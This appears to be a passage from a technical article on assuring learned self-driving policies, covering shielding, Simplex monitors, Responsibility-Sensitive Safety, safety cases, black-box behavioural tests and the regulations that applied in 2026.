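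One workaround is to train a second network to generate the camera images. A benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' contest uses a network that takes five inputs, a distance and some random numbers, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then needs ranges for only five inputs again. However, its proof covers only the images this network can generate, so it doesn't apply to a truck against low sun if the network never produces one.

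Other road users create a different difficulty, because a proof has to allow for everything they might do. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. Its possible positions span 5.5 metres after one second and 48.5 metres after three, by which time it may also have changed lanes. Six such cars nearby could together reach almost any part of the road ahead, so no plan could be proved safe, even in ordinary traffic. A useful proof therefore has to assume that other drivers behave reasonably, which requires a definition of reasonable behaviour.

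### Shielding a left turn

Checking actions at runtime is easier than proving something about the whole network, because a runtime safeguard only has to cover the actions available at that moment. One method, shielding, computes in advance which actions are safe enough in each state and restricts the policy to those.

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) tried this on a simulated left turn at a junction without signals. A pedestrian may cross, and another car may arrive from either side. The tested car can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate.

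They required the car to finish the turn without a collision with a probability above 0.9999. For each state s and action a, they calculated W(s, a), the highest probability of success that any later behaviour could achieve:

W(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b W(s′, b)

W is the probability of success, which is 1 once the car has finished the turn and 0 after a collision. It satisfies the Bellman equation, with this probability in place of the discounted reward. Solving the equation to check a requirement is a form of model checking. The shield allows an action if its W exceeds 0.9999. If no action qualifies, the car takes the one with the highest W. A small neural network then learned by deep Q-learning, choosing only among the allowed actions.

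Bouton and colleagues ran each policy 10,000 times with both the pedestrian and the other car:

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the shield | 0% | 28.5 |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0% | 87.3 |

The random policy had learned nothing and still had no collisions, so the shield alone was enough to prevent them. With a sound shield, a policy does not need to converge to be safe. Training only affects how quickly the car gets through the junction. As with the safe-exploration methods described earlier, the learned values are unreliable for the dangerous states that the car avoided in training, but the car doesn't use them because it follows the shield's safest action in those states.

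Bouton and colleagues also tried to reach the safety target without a shield by adjusting the reward. They gave a reward of 1 for finishing the turn and varied the collision penalty from 1 to 5, along with a small penalty for each time step. The resulting policies either missed the target or, with the largest collision penalty, stayed where they started. Among the policies that were no slower than choosing randomly from the actions the shield allowed, the safest used a collision penalty of 1.5.

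The absence of collisions in 10,000 test runs is only limited evidence that the shield is safe. By the zero-failure formula, it rules out collision rates above about 0.03% at 95% confidence, which is three times the permitted rate. The test traffic also followed the same model that Bouton and colleagues used to compute the shield.

The 0.9999 figure is also limited because it applies to each decision separately and assumes that the car does the safest thing from then on. If the car took a new risk of almost 1 in 10,000 at each of 28 decisions, the total risk would be nearly 0.3% per turn.

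The number of states is also a problem, because the two cars and the pedestrian have about 23 million joint states with positions rounded to 2 metres. Bouton and colleagues avoided computing W for all of them by solving one problem with only the other car and one with only the pedestrian, then allowing only the actions that passed both. But the safest response to the other car may endanger the pedestrian, so the combined guarantee is weaker than the two separate ones. If no action passed both, the self-driving car braked hard, which they describe as always safe at this junction.

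### Keeping a way out

A car can also check its plans while it drives, with no precomputed table. One method makes sure that it always has a fail-safe trajectory, a path it has already checked that ends in a safe state, such as standing still:

1. The policy proposes a manoeuvre.
2. The safeguard calculates the area the car might occupy during the first part of the manoeuvre, and the areas other road users could reach in that time.
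3. It searches for a fail-safe trajectory from the end of that first part that also avoids everywhere the others could reach.
4. If the areas do not overlap and a fail-safe trajectory exists, the car carries out the first part and stores the trajectory.
5. Otherwise, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it stored last time.

The safety argument is an induction. If the car has a fail-safe trajectory now, it either finds another before going further or follows the one it has. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that looks for a new trajectory twice a second covers 10 metres between attempts. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it takes another 33 metres to stop, so it needs at least 43 metres of road that no other road user could reach.

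*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a version that switches to a separate safety controller when the area the car could reach overlaps an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach. This follows the older Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely while a system was running.

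The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent a crash. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a small rover whose safe controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum braking a, the rover needs v² / (2a) metres to stop, so the monitor must reject any action that would leave less room than that. This version can also return control to the learned policy afterwards.

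*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the design to a car under the name Simplex-Drive. A deep reinforcement learning policy normally drives. The safe controller relies on velocity obstacles, which in their basic form are the velocities that would cause a collision if the other vehicles kept their current velocities. Chen and colleagues formally prove that the whole arrangement is correct. In simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the car stayed safe without losing performance, even when the learned policy strayed towards danger. Joseph Sifakis, a co-author, objects that nobody can measure how well tests cover a learned policy. The design avoids that problem because the proof does not depend on the policy's behaviour.

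### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Both of these methods need limits on what other road users may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They accept that no car can be guaranteed never to crash, because a surrounded car cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS is instead meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash.

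RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder.

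Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

For a heavy truck with a response time of one second, a = 1 and b_min = 3, the gap grows to 69 metres. A car in Li and colleagues' 70-metre merge zone would rarely find that much room in front of a truck.

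If the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If the rear car is standing still, it must not start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same result in KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about moving systems, and a method for turning the model into Python code for which the proof still holds.

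RSS also avoids the explosion of joint states. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each other vehicle and obeys the strictest one, so doubling the number of vehicles only doubles the computation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on careful definitions. If a car also had a duty to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front.

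### Learned parts inside the safeguard

Some recent designs combine safe-distance rules with learning. The driving system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses a safe distance to shape the reward and to select which of up to 11 networks controls the car. This is meant to avoid the jolts that can occur when control passes between a learned policy and a conventional controller. The system was safer and more efficient than the baselines in simulated two-lane traffic. But choosing a network by a safe-distance rule does not prove that the network's action is safe. The simulator also gave the car the exact positions of the other vehicles, so the results do not account for perception errors.

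Waymo calls its independent onboard layer for checking trajectories a "hard backstop", but that layer is partly learned. Learning may help it recognise dangers that fixed rules would miss, but it also creates a need for evidence about the checker as well as the driving system. In Simplex-Drive, the proof covers the component that takes over. Waymo's description includes no such proof and does not give the share of dangerous trajectories the layer catches.

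### What the guarantees depend on

All these safeguards rely on what the car perceives. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, the car can keep a provably safe distance from every vehicle it has detected and still hit the motorcycle. Smaller errors matter too. In the 40.4-metre example, if the front car is travelling at 18 metres per second but the sensors measure 20, the formula gives a distance that is 4.75 metres too short.

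Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy, with at least two independent systems to detect each object. Suppose each system misses a vehicle in one hour out of 31,600. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in a billion hours, which is the researchers' target for fatal errors. Engineers could check each system separately with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But if even one miss in 1,000 has a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both systems fail together about once in 32 million hours, or about 30 times the target rate.

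Other road users may also behave in ways that the model rules out. The pedestrians in Bouton and colleagues' model never move faster than 2 metres per second, so the calculation does not cover a child who runs into the road at 4. In RSS, the critical assumption is that the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, a car 40.4 metres behind that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared will hit it at about 14 metres per second. If the rear car can brake at 8 and does so immediately after the response time, it will just stop in time. A monitor can detect a broken assumption, but by then the car may have too little time to react.

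The safeguard also needs a fallback that works. Hard braking was always safe at Bouton and colleagues' simulated junction, but it would not be on ice or just in front of a loaded truck.

### Overcaution and stopping in dangerous places

More pessimistic assumptions are harder to break, but they make the car drive more cautiously. If RSS assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the gap in the example would grow from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. For cars 5 metres long, that would cut lane capacity from about 1,590 vehicles an hour to 1,020. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to brake each time.

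*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports a similar loss of performance in a small wheeled robot. Its designers underestimated the range of states from which the safe controller could recover, so the monitor switched to that controller too readily. Bouton and colleagues' shielded car took 28% longer to finish the turn than the unshielded one.

One reply is that much of this caution comes from crude calculations, and better ones would allow more actions without adding risk. In the braking example, a more precise calculation could recover up to 8 metres. Another reply is to accept a small, stated risk, as Bouton and colleagues do, because ruling out every conceivable crash can leave a car with no permitted action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as b_max, so that all manufacturers make the same assumptions about other drivers.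 All three replies are reasonable, but the last two make the guarantee depend partly on a decision about how much risk the public should accept.

Stopping can also create danger. A driver who travels at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stationary robotaxi until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it at more than 15 metres per second. Under a rule based on responsibility, the driver behind may be to blame, but Koopman argues that robotaxi crashes still count when the robotaxi is blameless. More complicated fallbacks can go wrong too, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

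A better fallback on a motorway is to continue to the hard shoulder or the next exit. That requires a much longer fail-safe trajectory, possibly across several lanes of traffic, and enough working sensors to follow it, which the car may not have if it is stopping because its sensors have failed. Designers can forbid fail-safe trajectories from ending on level crossings or in junctions, so that the car does not enter until it has a clear way out. The car might then wait a long time in heavy traffic.

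## What evidence is required before a policy drives on public roads?

A proof about braking distances, a simulated crash rate and a count of road miles are different kinds of evidence, and nobody can combine them into one score. New rules in China and at the United Nations therefore rely on a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN drafters chose this approach over a single performance threshold. The rules leave much of the judgement about what counts as enough evidence to the people who write and review the safety case.

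### How a safety case joins unlike evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the car in a stated operational design domain. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until a single kind of evidence can support each. For example, a proof can show that a safeguard keeps a safe distance from every vehicle it detects, but only sensor tests can show how many vehicles it detects. The case also lists its assumptions so reviewers can challenge them.

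Doubts add up when a claim depends on several others. If it depends on five smaller claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 25%. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can reduce doubt, but only if they don't share a weakness. A simulation and a track test that use the same model of truck drivers will both give misleading results if that model is wrong.

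The table gives a fragment of a safety case for the merging car, with invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry motorway ramps in daylight, the car collides in fewer than 4 merges per million. |
| Argument | Before a collision, the car either missed a vehicle that mattered or detected it and responded badly. The two rates must add up to less than 4 per million. |
| Evidence on detection | In 3 million recorded merges, the car missed no vehicle that mattered, so the rate is below 1 per million at 95% confidence. |
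| Evidence on responses | Importance sampling in simulation gives 1 collision per million merges, and at most 1.2 at 95% confidence. |
| Assumption | The labels on the recordings include every vehicle that was there. |
| Assumption | The software on the road is the version that the engineers tested. |
| Assumption (weakest link) | Truck drivers speed up to close the gap in one merge out of 100,000, as they do with human drivers. |

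The two limits add up to 2.2 collisions per million merges. This combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence and is well below the claimed maximum. But recordings of human merges can't show how truck drivers treat a car they recognise as automated. If those drivers close the gap ten times as often, the simulated rate rises to 10 per million and the claim is false.

Engineers can check this assumption much sooner than they can measure the crash rate. Suppose the car makes 50,000 merges with a safety driver on board. Truck drivers would close the gap three or more times in only about 1% of such trials if the assumed frequency is right, but in 88% if the true frequency is ten times higher. Even at the higher frequency, a trial would produce only half a crash on average, so engineers would learn very little from counting crashes.

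### Building the argument during training

A safety case for a learned policy also has to cover how the policy was trained. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an assurance method designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument. If the evidence fails at one stage, the team goes back to an earlier one.

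Their worked example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in eight unsafe zones. The stages are:

1. Scoping. The team describes the vehicle and its surroundings and sets safety requirements. The example vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
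2. Requirements for the policy. The team turns these into terms that engineers can train and test. They apply to whole sequences of actions, because it is hard to say whether a single action is safe by itself. The team also marks any requirement that conflicts with reaching the goal.
3. Data. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, so the team examines whatever generates the states, usually a simulator. It should match the real sensors and dynamics and cover the operating environment, and training should explore widely and revisit states where appropriate. The developers plan their training and tests, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers may not see.
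4. Training. The developers design the reward, train one or more policies, log their choices and run their own tests.
5. Verification. The independent team tests the chosen policy, especially in situations likely to make it fail, and uses formal methods where it can.
6. Deployment. Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log the sequences of states that lead to failures.

Imrie and colleagues don't accept a high reward as evidence of safety, because a policy can earn one through unwanted behaviour. Developers use the reward to check whether learning is progressing, and the verification team uses separate measures.

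| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Independent tests, random starts (500 runs) | Independent tests, starts near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the developers' tests but failed to meet two requirements when it started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage, so the example never reaches deployment. The failure shows why an independent team should choose some of the tests.

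The numbers themselves are weaker evidence. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results are averages. If half the missions spent no time in unsafe zones and the other half spent 32 steps there, the average would be 16, even though half the missions broke the limit. The success rates are also too close to the required 60% to show with much confidence whether the policy meets it. A policy with a true success rate of 58% would pass the developers' test about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of exactly 60% would score 57.6% or lower in the last test about a quarter of the time.

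The printed formulas also contain two errors. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for collisions, and the formulas for the formal check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that the software used the correct versions, but in a real project a reviewer would need to check the code as well as the evidence it produces.

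AMLAS-RL does not specify what fraction of the state-action space training must cover. Based on their experience, the example's developers planned an initial 500 episodes of up to 500 steps, or at most 250,000 decisions. The policy receives 48 sensor readings, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 280 trillion possible states. The team must judge whether what the policy learned in so few states carries over to the rest. It must also judge whether the simulator is accurate enough, but the example assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly.

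### A driving test for black boxes

AMLAS-RL needs the developer's cooperation from the start, but an outside examiner may have access only to the finished car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for this situation. Its lead author is Henry Liu, the Michigan researcher behind the rarity theorem.

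The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in or turning left across traffic. For cut-ins, the testers vary the gap and the relative speed within ranges taken from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They rate each case's difficulty by how hard the car must brake, leave out trivial cases and those no human driver could handle, and choose more difficult cases than easy ones. Each case runs three times, and a single collision fails the case. To pass the test, the car must pass every case for all 14 skills.

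A pass is meant to give 95% confidence that the car has the skill. This assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that an easy case represents a wider range of similar cases than a hard one does. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure among those similar cases to zero. But the autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested failed some cases similar to ones they had passed, so the true confidence could be well below 95%.

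The Driving Intelligence Test measures crashes per mile in simulated traffic, using the importance sampling methods described earlier. Liu and colleagues set no maximum crash rate, so someone else has to decide what rate is acceptable.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware system, in a simulation of the Mcity track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). It passed 6 of the 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane in 71%. It was often overcautious in the skills it passed, for example overreacting to cut-ins in 81% of cases.

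In about 3,500 simulated laps, the system's estimated crash rate was 3 per 1,000 miles. Simulated human drivers in the same environment crashed about 3 times per million miles, so the system crashed roughly 1,000 times as often. The laps also revealed faults that nobody was looking for. At one roundabout, the car got stuck after replanning its path around a vehicle that had edged in. The developers fixed this fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The car received the exact positions of other vehicles, so these failures do not include perception errors.

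The only commercial system in the study was a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. On the real track, it passed all five cases with a dummy car turning left across its path and all five with a dummy child crossing the road. For each skill, five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues present the track tests as a demonstration of the method, not a full assessment. The software is also old, since *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study, already included track tests in May 2025.

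### Standards that bear on learned policies

Four industry standards can help a manufacturer organise such evidence. UL 4600 gives methods for assessing a complete safety case, and ISO 34502 gives a framework for scenario tests. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by inadequate design rather than malfunction, such as a policy that pulls out in front of a truck because its reward made a 1% crash risk worth taking. ISO/PAS 8800 is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

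Liu and colleagues object that these standards concentrate on the vehicle's own functions and neglect how it behaves in traffic. The objection is too strong for UL 4600, because a manufacturer can include behavioural test results as evidence in a safety case. But UL 4600 is a standard for assessing the safety argument, so applying it does not establish a crash rate if the evidence for one is missing.

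### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | Who judges the evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Inspectors, with tests by third-party laboratories | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authorities | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authorities | In force |
| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government | Detailed rules still to come |
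| United States, federal | The manufacturer, before sale | No federal approval of driving systems |
| California | State agencies | Permits required |

China formally released GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, on 30 July, and its industry ministry announced it in early August. The standard requires systems to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, whether they can hand control back to a human or do not need one. Manufacturers must run simulations, track tests and road tests. The inspection then covers the company's safety management and safety file, and third-party laboratories run their own tests to confirm the car's abilities, using a common set of scenarios. The ministry's announcement lists no minimum mileage and no separate requirements for learned components.

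*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that its author compiled with the help of language models and checked with experts in China, lists a separate mandatory standard for software updates. Manufacturers must have a system for managing updates, including those sent over the air. On 10 November a national committee published six drafts of non-binding guidance on artificial intelligence in vehicles, one of them about testing end-to-end driving systems. A draft traffic law would add a compulsory test of whether the car obeys traffic rules.

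**The United Nations.** China helped to lead the drafting of the UN rules, which put less weight on fixed tests. In March the co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the official session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must run the simulations, track tests and road trials mentioned earlier, and show that their simulators are credible. Every car must also record safety data that authorities can inspect, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

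The standard of a competent and careful human driver can be interpreted in different ways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed in May that manufacturers explain how they apply it. Manufacturers could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. The crash searches described earlier showed that the choice of driver model can change how many crashes count against the car.

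An older UN regulation, No. 156, partly covers software updates and requires an audited process for managing them. The regulation of learned components is less settled, and a UN working group is still drafting a reference document on artificial intelligence in vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs lists the document for submission in June 2027.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets procedures for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. An authority reviews the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management and has the car tested in traffic scenarios. No fixed number of road miles can replace that review. UN regulations can also enter EU law, either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025).

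The UK's 2024 Act uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's commentary on the UN vote, notes that the UK still has to write the secondary legislation and guidance needed to implement the Act. Those rules will have to specify what evidence a manufacturer must supply and how authorities treat updates.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, including for a faulty software update, but it does not require a safety case, scenario tests or a minimum mileage before a driving system goes on sale. That could change, as the US told the UN group in January that it intended to publish the draft global rules for public comment, and in October NHTSA submitted a paper outlining possible chapters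 on safety cases, safety management and validation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

California requires companies to get state approval before their autonomous vehicles drive on public roads, even though no federal agency has approved the driving policy. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger rides.

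### Self-certification or prior approval

The main argument for self-certification is that delaying deployment can lead to deaths. By Waymo's figures, its fleet has about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same distance. If such a fleet were held back for six months and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 320 more injury crashes. Manufacturers also know their systems better than any authority, and they can fix a dangerous fault immediately if nobody has to approve the repair.

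But Waymo's figures come from cars already on the road. Before release, nobody knows whether a new company's car is safer than a human driver, and the company has a financial interest in believing it is. A fleet the size of Waymo's with twice the human injury rate would cause about 15 extra injury crashes a week. Outside review may also increase public trust. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in an automated vehicle.

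Sifakis favours rules set in advance. He told Yicai that American companies mostly publish statistics they choose themselves, which leaves no clear rule for proving safety. He said China's compliance tests may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run. But he also says that no adequate theory of test coverage exists for automated vehicles, so government laboratories also lack one to apply.

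Monitoring after release would soon show if a large fleet injured people too often, but it could take much longer to reveal a rare fatal fault. An approval test of a few hundred scenarios would probably miss such a fault too. Review before release therefore helps mainly if reviewers can examine the company's safety argument, including what the sensors might miss and which assumptions about other drivers might be wrong. Reviewers need access to the company's data and enough expertise to dispute its reasoning.

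Updates make either system harder to run. If an authority has to approve every version, even urgent repairs must wait. If it approves only the company's process for updates, the company decides whether a retrained policy is still safe. An outside simulation test of each version could make the authority less reliant on the company's judgment. The 3,500 laps in Liu and colleagues' study took 936 hours (39 days) on several cloud machines, so testing every release this way would require much more computing power or fewer releases.
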